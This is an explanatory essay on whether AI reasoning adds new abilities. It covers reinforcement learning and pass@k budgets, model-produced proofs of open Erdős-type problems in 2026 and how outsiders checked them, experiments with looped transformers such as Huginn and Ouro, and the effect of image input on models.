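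At similar lengths, R1's responses were about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift to another point of view. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. On a chemistry problem, R1's response included the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", whereas V3's went straight to a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought", in which one model simulates a discussion between people with different personalities and expertise.

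To test whether these habits improve answers, Kim and colleagues intervened on a smaller model distilled from R1. A sparse autoencoder had split the activations of one layer into 32,768 features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and added its vector to the activations at every token while the model tried 1,024 puzzles. Each puzzle involved combining a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, the model can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

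| Intervention on the surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Strengthened | 54.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Weakened | 23.8% |

With this feature strengthened, the model also checked its work and backtracked more often. Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, but still about 4 percentage points more than random features unrelated to conversation.

A direction in the activations that marks surprise contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the puzzles it was failing. This is strong evidence that performance can double without any new ability. It doesn't show where the ability came from, because the model had already learned from R1's chains of thought. The "society" is also more an interpretation than a finding, since a single reasoner who rechecks more often would produce many of the same phrases.

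Kim and colleagues also trained small base models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting. Questions and changes of perspective became more frequent, though neither was rewarded. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning can produce a useful habit without rewarding it directly, and it works faster when the habit is already common.

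### How many tries count as "already there"?

The claim that a model already had an ability is trivial unless the number of tries is limited. A language model's final operation gives every token a probability above zero, so any text could appear, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. The same is true of a network with random weights, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution. Common sampling settings, however, can make some texts impossible. Yue and colleagues, for example, discarded the least likely tokens, those that make up the last 5 per cent of the probability.

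A sensible definition therefore needs a budget of tries. Under this definition, a model has an ability at budget K if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem of that kind within K tries, and somebody can tell which try succeeded. Training creates an ability at budget K if the base model lacks it at that budget and the trained model has it at a budget of a few tries. A model with a small probability p of success per try needs about 0.7/p tries to reach a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, so a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time needs about 69.

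At a budget of 1,000 tries, most of the gains that Yue and colleagues studied do not count as new abilities, because the base models solved the problems within 128 to 1,024 tries. Solving the programming puzzles that Sun and colleagues used does count as new at a budget of 128, but those tries cannot show whether it would at a million. Even the claim about 128 tries needs care, because a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time. Failure across a whole family of similar problems is much better evidence than failure on one.

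The exact budget of tries may matter less than it seems, because the gains from extra tries tend to shrink. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on a set of hard mathematics problems and concludes that another 100 tries would not solve many more of them. A later model that solves the remaining problems can do something GPT-5 could not do even with that many tries. But later models also differ in their initial training, so this wouldn't show that reinforcement learning made the difference.

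### Solving problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no complete solution exists for a model to have memorised. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that an arrangement based on a square grid was close to the best possible, so the number of pairs could grow only barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

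A single success doesn't show how many attempts failed before it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test on 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and no human help or internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

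A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets:

| Problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
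| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. All these attempts together cost over $220,000. So Astra can solve two of these problems reliably and three occasionally, but a few more attempts didn't help with most of the rest. The other models' scores are less informative because one failed attempt can't show that a model lacks an ability. For example, Astra solved problem 548 in only one of its three attempts.

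Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is an example of the level of difficulty. The problem is to find how small the numbers in a set can be if no two subsets have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and 3, 5, 6, 7 is slightly better because its largest number is 7. Erdős conjectured that with n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that, whatever the fraction, the largest number can be smaller than that for some n.

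The four proofs of problem 126 appear to contain three distinct arguments, which prove results of different strength. That would be strange if the model were reproducing a solution from its training text. The variation looks more like the result of repeated search with methods the model can apply in several ways.

### From single results to hundreds

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 families, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed. Most of the rest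 are solutions to special cases.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. A prompt can contain the key idea of a proof, so the missing prompts make it harder to tell whether the proofs are evidence of new abilities.

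By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

The most famous result so far had more human help. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

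### What outsiders have checked

The amount of independent checking varies a great deal:

| Result | Checks | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof, and a Lean version followed | How much searching the model did |
| Five Erdős problems, by September | Epoch ran the model itself, and Lean's checker accepted each proof | How new the ideas are |
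| 372 families of results, October | About 42% have a complete Lean proof | Whether the Lean statements match the original problems, and whether the other proofs are correct |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers | Outside confirmation that the Lean statement is the real problem |

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports the outside check of the unit distance proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the Lean version, which took 1.2 million lines for an 18-page argument. Most of those lines prove a known theorem that the original proof could cite. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

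Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one and that the code matches any accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the written argument in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

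Corrections to the October manuscripts began within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error came to light. Engadget says an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since Engadget also says that mathematicians still need to assess the work.

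### New to mathematics, and new to the model

A correct proof of an open problem may still contain few new ideas. In August, OpenAI published ten results from Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the system generated the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts. One result settled a long-standing question in group theory by finding a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another mathematician, Stephen Miller, said that a different proof in the batch used, without credit, an argument he had published in 2016.

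These complaints about credit are serious, and they make the results less surprising, but they don't show that the model merely retrieved an answer. The 2016 and 2019 papers had been public for years, and nobody had combined them to settle the question. Human mathematicians also build many of their proofs from existing techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, so it is too early to say how original Astra's proofs are. Carchidi would add that every proof began with somebody's prompt, but that objection is about who started the work rather than the model's ability.

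The 2026 results therefore establish that models can produce correct mathematics that was in no textbook. They don't show whether reasoning training created the ability, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with its base model. Problem 74 would be a good first test for that comparison. Astra solved it in all six attempts, at an average cost of about $160 per attempt, and checking the proofs in Lean would rule out lucky guesses. A thousand attempts by the base model at that price would cost about $160,000, less than Epoch spent on all its attempts. If the base model failed every time, even with examples in its prompt of how to use the tools, then training would have created the ability, as measured with a budget of 1,000 attempts.

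## What does looping inside the network add?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not the number of layers in a forward pass. A looped model runs some of its layers several times within one pass, so it can do more steps in sequence before it writes anything.

How much looping adds depends on the comparison. Looped models usually do better than ordinary models with the same number of weights, but they also do far more computation. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model that has as many layers as the looped model runs through, counting each repeat, and there is less evidence that looping helps in that case.

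### Three turns of the block

The looped model that Geiping and colleagues built is called Huginn. Its prelude P turns the text into vectors e, its shared block R updates a state by the rule sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), and its coda C turns the last state into next-token probabilities p. If the block runs three times from the random starting state s₀, the whole computation is

p = C(R(e, R(e, R(e, s₀))))

An ordinary stack of 2 + 4 × 3 + 2 = 16 layers, containing three copies of Huginn's four-layer block, would give the same result as looping the block three times. The unfolding argument about consciousness relies on this equivalence.

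An ordinary 16-layer network can have different weights in each of the three copies of the block. The looped network is the special case in which those weights are equal, so it can't compute anything that an ordinary network of the same depth couldn't. Looping does save memory, because the computer stores the block's weights only once. It might also make good solutions easier to find in training, but it takes an experiment to establish that.

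The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use a simpler arrangement. The whole stack of layers loops, and the only input to each turn after the first is the result of the previous turn. Huginn needs e as an input on every turn because it starts from random numbers. Geiping and colleagues compare this to improving a guess by repeated small corrections, which works only if each correction uses the data.

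### When the input sets the number of turns

A looped model can spend more turns on some inputs than on others. Ouro does this with an exit gate, a small added component that produces a probability of stopping, λ, after each turn. The probability of having stopped by turn n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model stops at the first turn where this reaches a preset threshold. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the first three turns (invented figures). The totals are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after three turns, while a threshold of 0.9 makes it run all four turns that Ouro's training allowed. This involves no random draw, so the same weights and text always give the same number of turns.

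Huginn can stop looping without a gate. Geiping and colleagues ended the loop once the next-token probabilities had almost stopped changing from one turn of the loop to the next. On exam questions, the model took an average of 3.5 more turns for moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. With this stopping rule, its score on a conversation test barely changed, from 5.63 to 5.56.

They also tried starting each loop from the final state of the previous token's loop, which saved another one or two turns. A standard transformer can look up stored results from earlier passes, but it never feeds the final state of one pass into the start of the next. The state that Huginn passes on still comes from the weights, the text and the starting numbers, so passing it on makes no difference on the determination reading.

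If the loop has a maximum number of turns, a single unrolled network can still handle every input, because it can be built to the maximum depth and ignore the layers after the point where the loop would exit. In theory, looping could matter most when there is no maximum, because the serial depth of a pass can then grow with the input.

### What a loop can compute in theory

Giannou and colleagues proved in 2023 that looped transformers can act as programmable computers. *LoopCoder-v2* summarises the result as showing that a constant number of looped layers can emulate a general-purpose computer with a set of instructions. The layers serve as the processor, and the input contains the program and its data.

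Saunshi and colleagues (2025) proved that each pass through the loop can simulate one step of a written chain of thought, according to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026). Saunshi's team also found that a network of L layers looped T times nearly matches one with L × T layers on reasoning tasks. They call the intermediate states "latent thoughts" because each can hold what a reasoning model would have written down.

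A turn of the loop can do more than a written step, because it updates every position in the text at once, while a written step adds one token. A chain of thought takes 1,000 steps to track 1,000 swaps of five objects. A looped block could in principle combine the swaps in pairs, halving their number each turn, and finish in about ten turns. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* proves a general version of this advantage for problems that split into parallel parts. It also finds that written reasoning has an advantage on some problems where a good estimate is feasible but an exact answer isn't, because sampling tokens introduces randomness.

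Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a neural network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can determine whether a chain of links connects two points. A network of fixed depth can't do this if standard conjectures hold. A looped model could reach the required depth by reusing its existing weights.

These theorems assume that the number of turns grows with the input, or at least with the length of the computation. Ouro never takes more than four turns in normal use, so the TC0 limit applies to it as it does to any standard transformer. Training also has to find the right weights, as it does with written steps, and this proved difficult for loops.

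### Huginn and its unlooped twin

Huginn has 3.5 billion weights, of which about 1.5 billion are in the shared block. Geiping and colleagues trained it on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code. The number of turns varied randomly during training and averaged 32.

A looped network does not always benefit from its loop. The first two attempts to train this model failed. In one, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token in a text. In the other, it learned to ignore the state from the previous turn of the loop, so its predictions were no better after 32 turns than after one. The third attempt, with a changed architecture and a lower learning rate, worked.

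The finished model depends heavily on its loop. On a set of school mathematics problems, with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 42 per cent with 32 turns of the loop and zero with one. On the harder part of a science test called ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles below), its score rose from 23 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, with four turns to 38 per cent with 32.

To measure how much the loop contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture on the same data, but had it run the shared block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 10 per cent of the mathematics problems and the second model solved 2 per cent. On science questions that mainly test recall, Huginn scored 81 per cent and the second model 73 per cent, a proportionally smaller gap.

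The twin had as many weights as Huginn but ran through 8 layers, while Huginn typically ran through 132. The comparison shows that the extra computation was useful, but not that a loop is the best way to use it. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights would take. OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights that was trained on five times as much text as Huginn, scored 66 per cent on the same mathematics problems.

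Geiping and colleagues suspect that Huginn is better at reasoning about facts than at storing them. When they added a relevant fact to each question in a science quiz, Huginn's score rose from 38 to 49 per cent. But two ordinary models in the same comparison gained slightly more, so Huginn's gain is weak evidence for the idea. Zhu and colleagues tested it properly.

### Storing facts and combining them

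Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Training began with eight turns but became unstable, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the number to four. The smaller model's 24 layers therefore act as 96, and the larger model's 48 as 192.

They compared the results with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are about three times the size:

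| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro's large lead on competition mathematics may have little to do with looping. The last stage of its initial training included questions with worked solutions, and its training data differed from Qwen3's throughout. When Zhu and colleagues compared versions trained to write out long chains of thought, the larger Ouro scored 64.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition and the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 73.0. The two were almost level on another set of olympiad problems. Ouro also uses more computation than its size suggests, because four turns take roughly as much as one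 pass through a model four times as large.

Two smaller experiments are more informative because they changed only the loop. In one, Zhu and colleagues invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small networks to memorise them. The networks stored about 2 bits of information per weight with or without a loop, so running the same weights again doesn't let a network store more facts.

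The other experiment tested whether networks could combine what they knew. The networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and give the answer without writing any steps. For expressions of 24 operations, the results were:

| Network | Layers run in total | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, no loop | 2 | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, 6 turns | 12 | 78.0% |
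| 3 layers, 4 turns | 12 | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, 2 turns | 12 | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, no loop | 12 | 34.8% |

The last four networks all run through 12 layers, so they do about the same amount of computation, and the 12-layer network has the most weights. Two of the looped networks still did much better. Their advantage was much smaller on expressions of 10 operations, where the ordinary network already scored 94 per cent. A loop seems to make it easier to learn a procedure that repeats the same operation many times.

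On the ability reading, then, Ouro solves problems that a model with the same weights and fewer loops can't. Zhu and colleagues also trained it with the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1, but it didn't improve significantly. They suggest that models this small may have had little left to gain after so much training on worked solutions.

### Tiny models and the ARC puzzles

Some of the most publicised looped systems are not language models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released by Sapient Intelligence in 2025, has only 27 million weights. It solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the tasks in ARC-AGI, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. One part of the model updates only after another part has run several times. Sapient reported a score of about 40 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, higher than the scores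 of some far larger language models of the time.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured a score of 32 per cent on tasks it does not publish. It then changed parts of the system one at a time to see which contributed most to the score. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only a few points. An outer loop, which passes the model's result back through it for refinement, had a much larger effect. So did training on many altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated.

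The training data also included the example pairs from the test tasks, but not the answers. When ARC Prize trained the model on those pairs alone, it scored about 31 per cent on the public tasks, compared with 41 per cent after full training. Most of its performance therefore came from learning those particular tasks rather than from practice on others.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model adjusts its weights to a puzzle's example pairs before it attempts the test grid, which makes it harder to tell what its built-in capabilities are. A chatbot receives the example pairs in its prompt and has to work out the rule with weights that don't change. Both are legitimate ways to solve a puzzle, but a score obtained after training on the examples doesn't measure what looping does with an unfamiliar problem.

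The Tiny Recursive Model, which Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, supports ARC Prize's finding about the two-speed design. It replaces the two parts with a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, and scored about 45 per cent on the same version of ARC-AGI. It also trains on the test tasks' example pairs.

### Is it the loop or the depth?

Sesodia and colleagues compared looped and ordinary networks of the same depth on a puzzle whose intermediate steps are all known. The network receives a shuffled list of arrows that link 16 numbered points in a circle, and must output the point reached from a given start after a given number of steps. From point 3, for example, four steps might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. Training never used the intermediate points as targets.

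Sesodia and colleagues trained two networks, one that ran its 4 layers eight times and one with 32 different layers and eight times as many weights. They trained each network five times at three learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.

| Learning rate | Looped networks that solved the task | Ordinary networks that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
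| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest rate, the loop appears decisive. At the middle rate, the ordinary networks almost matched the looped ones, which confirms that 32 different layers can solve the task. The loop made a solution easier to find over a wider range of settings. With 32 points instead of 16, one of the three looped networks learned to follow up to six steps. The other two did no better than the ordinary networks, which never got past the first step.

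The looped networks also solved the task differently from the ordinary ones. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each intermediate point of the walk from the networks' activations. In most of the networks that ran eight turns, the points appeared in order, about one step per turn. A network with 8 layers and only four turns fitted several steps into each turn. In the ordinary networks that solved the task, the probes could read almost nothing until layer 25, and then the intermediate points and the answer appeared close together in the last few layers.

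A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Sesodia and colleagues also interfered with the computation. Partway through a run, they replaced the state in the loop with the state from a run that had a different starting point. When they did this after the second turn or later, two of the three networks tested always finished the other run's walk and gave its answer. The third did so from the sixth turn onwards. This shows that the state in the loop holds the current position in these networks.

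On the explanation reading, this result supports the view that loops can be understood, because "one step per turn" is a short rule that predicts what the network does inside. Sesodia and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate of progress per turn on problems like the swaps of five objects. But all of these results come from tiny networks on artificial tasks. When Lu and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn's states turn by turn, they found little evidence of a chain of steps. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have missed the chain because they used no probes, or that Huginn never formed one because its number of turns kept changing during training.

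### When more turns stop helping

If each turn adds another step of reasoning, a model should get better the longer it runs. Ouro doesn't. Zhu and colleagues ran it for up to twice as many turns as it had trained with:

| Turns | Larger Ouro, general knowledge | Smaller Ouro, olympiad problems | Larger Ouro, olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
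| 3 | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes by the third turn. A fifth turn slightly raises the smaller model's olympiad score, to 72.3 per cent, but by the sixth turn all three scores are lower than at the fourth. By the eighth, the larger model has lost about half of its olympiad score. The olympiad figures are for the versions that also write a chain of thought, and slightly worse predictions at each token can add up over a long answer.

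Huginn holds up better because it trained with a varying number of turns. Its states tend to settle towards a fixed point, a state s* that the block leaves unchanged:

R(e, s*) = s*

A model that has reached a fixed point is stable and has an obvious moment to stop, but extra turns no longer compute anything. How many turns Huginn benefits from depends on the question and on how much material it has to work through. On the harder ARC questions, its score levelled off after 8 to 12 turns without examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. On prompts that involve numbers, some of its states follow a regular orbit instead of settling at a point. In other looped models, Blayney and colleagues (2026) found cycles in which each turn repeats the same stages of processing.

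Repeating a block also helps less than adding new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues (2026) estimated that running a block r times improves a model's predictions about as much as having r^0.46 different blocks would. Running a block four times is then equivalent to having 1.9 different blocks, and running it 32 times is equivalent to having 4.9. Their estimate is for predicting ordinary text, which depends a good deal on stored facts, so it may understate how much looping helps with multi-step problems.

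*LoopCoder-v2* reports the most abrupt limit. It describes four programming models with 7 billion weights each, all trained on 18 trillion tokens and differing in the number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software, they scored:

| Turns | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% |
| 3 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.4% |

A second turn brought a very large gain, and a third made the models worse than they were with one. But these models use an unusual kind of loop. To save time, each position starts a new turn from the previous turn's state at the position before it, so the computer can work on several turns at once. *LoopCoder-v2* attributes the decline to this offset, arguing that the mismatch does the same harm on every turn while each further turn helps less.

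That explanation is plausible, but it is unproven because none of the four models has an ordinary loop to compare with. The paper also states that the offset's harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit of a turn, but this ratio means very little because the harm is measured as a distance between activations and the benefit as a change in probabilities. The scores give good reason not to assume that more turns are better, but they are weak evidence that two is the limit for looped models in general.

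Looping doesn't seem to make written reasoning unnecessary, at least with only two turns of the loop. The two-turn model scored 35.4 per cent on a set of programming contest problems, and 62.3 per cent after further training to write a chain of thought.

### Training a loop to keep looking

Whether a loop settles on one answer depends partly on what training rewards. *Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles with several solutions. One puzzle was to add five queens to a 10-by-10 chessboard that already held five, so that no queen attacked another. Training usually judges only the answer after the last turn of the loop. Their method takes an answer after every turn and counts only the best one, so different turns can arrive at different solutions.

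Both kinds of network trained with 16 turns of the loop and then ran for 64. On average, the networks trained in the new way passed through 91 per cent of the valid solutions to a puzzle, compared with 46 per cent for the usual training. In a separate test with a map-colouring puzzle, the networks saw only one solution per map during training. Those trained in the new way still found 29 per cent of the valid solutions they had not seen, compared with 14 per cent for the usual training, or 25 per cent when Takashiro and colleagues started the loop several times.

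A collection of answers is useful only to someone who can check them, as with pass@k. Takashiro and colleagues had Huginn write each program six times, with between 4 and 32 loops per token, and counted a problem as solved if any version passed the tests. Their training gave a modest benefit. Huginn solved 44.2 per cent of a set of short programming problems after it, compared with 39.2 per cent after the usual training.

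### Do models learn when to stop?

Ouro's exit gate works reasonably well. With an average of 2.5 turns, the smaller model scored about 66 per cent on general knowledge, about a point below its score with all four turns. The gate was first trained together with the rest of the model. Then the other weights were frozen, and the gate alone was trained to predict whether another turn would improve the next-token prediction.

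*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) identifies a problem with the first stage. The gate's probabilities also determine how much each turn counts in training. If the gate tends to stop late, the early turns get little training and their answers stay poor, so stopping late appears to be the better choice.

They tested this on arithmetic like that in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, with up to six turns. They trained some networks with a gate and others with fixed weightings for each turn. After training, they gave the second group a simple rule to stop when the most likely answer was far enough ahead of the next. With weightings that favoured early turns, this rule reached 95 per cent accuracy after 1.4 turns on average. The best comparable gate needed 2.8 turns and never reached 98 per cent. New gates fitted after training worked well on the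 networks trained with fixed weightings but badly on those trained with a gate. So the original gate did worse because of how it had shaped the network during training, not because it was unable to choose a good stopping point.

For Ouro itself, the difference between the gate and the best simple rule was small. Popescu and colleagues compared the two on six tests for each model size. In the 12 comparisons, the simple rule was more accurate in five, used fewer turns in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences were a fraction of a percentage point, measured in a single run. A rule as crude as "stop when the answer no longer changes much" performs about as well as the gate, so there is little reason to describe the gate as judging how hard a question is.

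### What is known about Astra

The open models have at most a few billion weights, so reports that OpenAI used the same idea in GPT-6 Astra attracted a lot of attention in September 2026. The only evidence is still the unnamed source in *The Information* and the reply by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki did not confirm or deny the loop, and neither statement includes a number of layers or turns.

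Pachocki's remark is compatible with the report. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), a 50-layer model that ran its layers four times would have a depth of 200, within Pachocki's limit. An ordinary 200-layer model would also be within that limit, so his remark can't confirm the report. It does make it unlikely that Astra runs through thousands of layers before producing each word.

Doubling the depth could help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the problem. If a network can combine swaps in pairs, doubling the number of rounds raises the number of swaps it can handle from about 1,000 to about a million. But when each step depends on the one before, twice the depth allows only twice as many steps, while a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens allows 10,000 passes in sequence. We can't tell from Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems how much a loop contributed, if Astra has one. To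 find out, OpenAI would have to train an ordinary model of the same depth on the same data and give it the same problems.

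## Do images, tools, memory and continuous running free a model from its prompt?

On the initiation reading, a system exceeds its input if it acts without an identifiable trigger. Looping does not help Astra meet this standard, since software has to call it first, however many layers it runs through before writing a word. Images, tools, memory and timers look more promising, because a model that has them can keep working for days after anyone last typed a request.

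### How a picture becomes input

A transformer works on vectors, so other software has to convert pictures and sounds into vectors first. One common method cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16. A small network called an encoder turns each square into a vector of the same length as the vector for a word, and the model processes all 196 along with the text. Sound goes through a similar process, with short slices of time instead of squares. Some models also produce movements as tokens. RT-2, a robot controller that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, outputs eight whole numbers for each movement, which encode how far the arm should shift and turn, how wide the gripper should be, and whether to stop.

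Adding images leaves the formula for a single step the same but makes the current input much larger. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits before compression, compared with at most 64 for "Write me a story". A multimodal model's answer can therefore depend on its surroundings in far more detail than a text model's.

A camera that stays on can also trigger a model without a typed request. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* mentions companion robots for elderly people that work roughly this way, with a person's movement setting off an action. The robot's log would record the movement that triggered it, even if the robot seemed to speak unprompted.

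### Taking the picture away

A model may answer a question about a picture with little use of the picture itself. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017), Goyal, Khot and colleagues examined a popular set of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87 per cent of those that began "Do you see a". The researchers therefore paired photographs with similar ones for which the same question has a different answer, so that a model has to use the picture to get both right.

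In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the pictures altogether, giving models university-level exam questions without their figures. Google's Gemini Pro still got 42.9 per cent right, about twice what guessing would achieve. Some of the questions can be answered without the figures, and some may have been in the training data.

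In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading models notice changes to familiar pictures. They added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, made similar changes to animals, flags and game boards, and asked the models to count. On average the models gave the right number only 17 per cent of the time, and usually gave the number for the unaltered version. Newer models may well do better.

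These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models only respond to stimuli. A model that counts three stripes when the picture shows four is relying too much on what its weights store about the brand and too little on the picture. But this independence from the input is only an error, so it wouldn't count as freedom.

### Solving a maze by making a film

Some video models solve problems that nobody trained them to solve. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, such as a drawing of a maze and a request to move a marker to the exit. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they scored. Veo 3 produced at least one correct path in ten attempts for 78 per cent of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14 per cent for its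 predecessor, Veo 2.

The service uses a language model to rewrite the user's instruction before the video model receives it, so the solution might have come from the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this by giving the mazes to Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own, and it could not solve them reliably from the picture. The frames of the video seem to work like written steps, with each position of the marker leading to the next. Nobody set out to train the video model on mazes, but its training videos may have included people solving them.

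A game released after a model's training data ends is a cleaner test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a recorded run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in such a game, *Slay the Spire 2*. The first *Slay the Spire* had been out for years, so the model may have known a good deal about how to play. One successful run also doesn't show how often the model loses.

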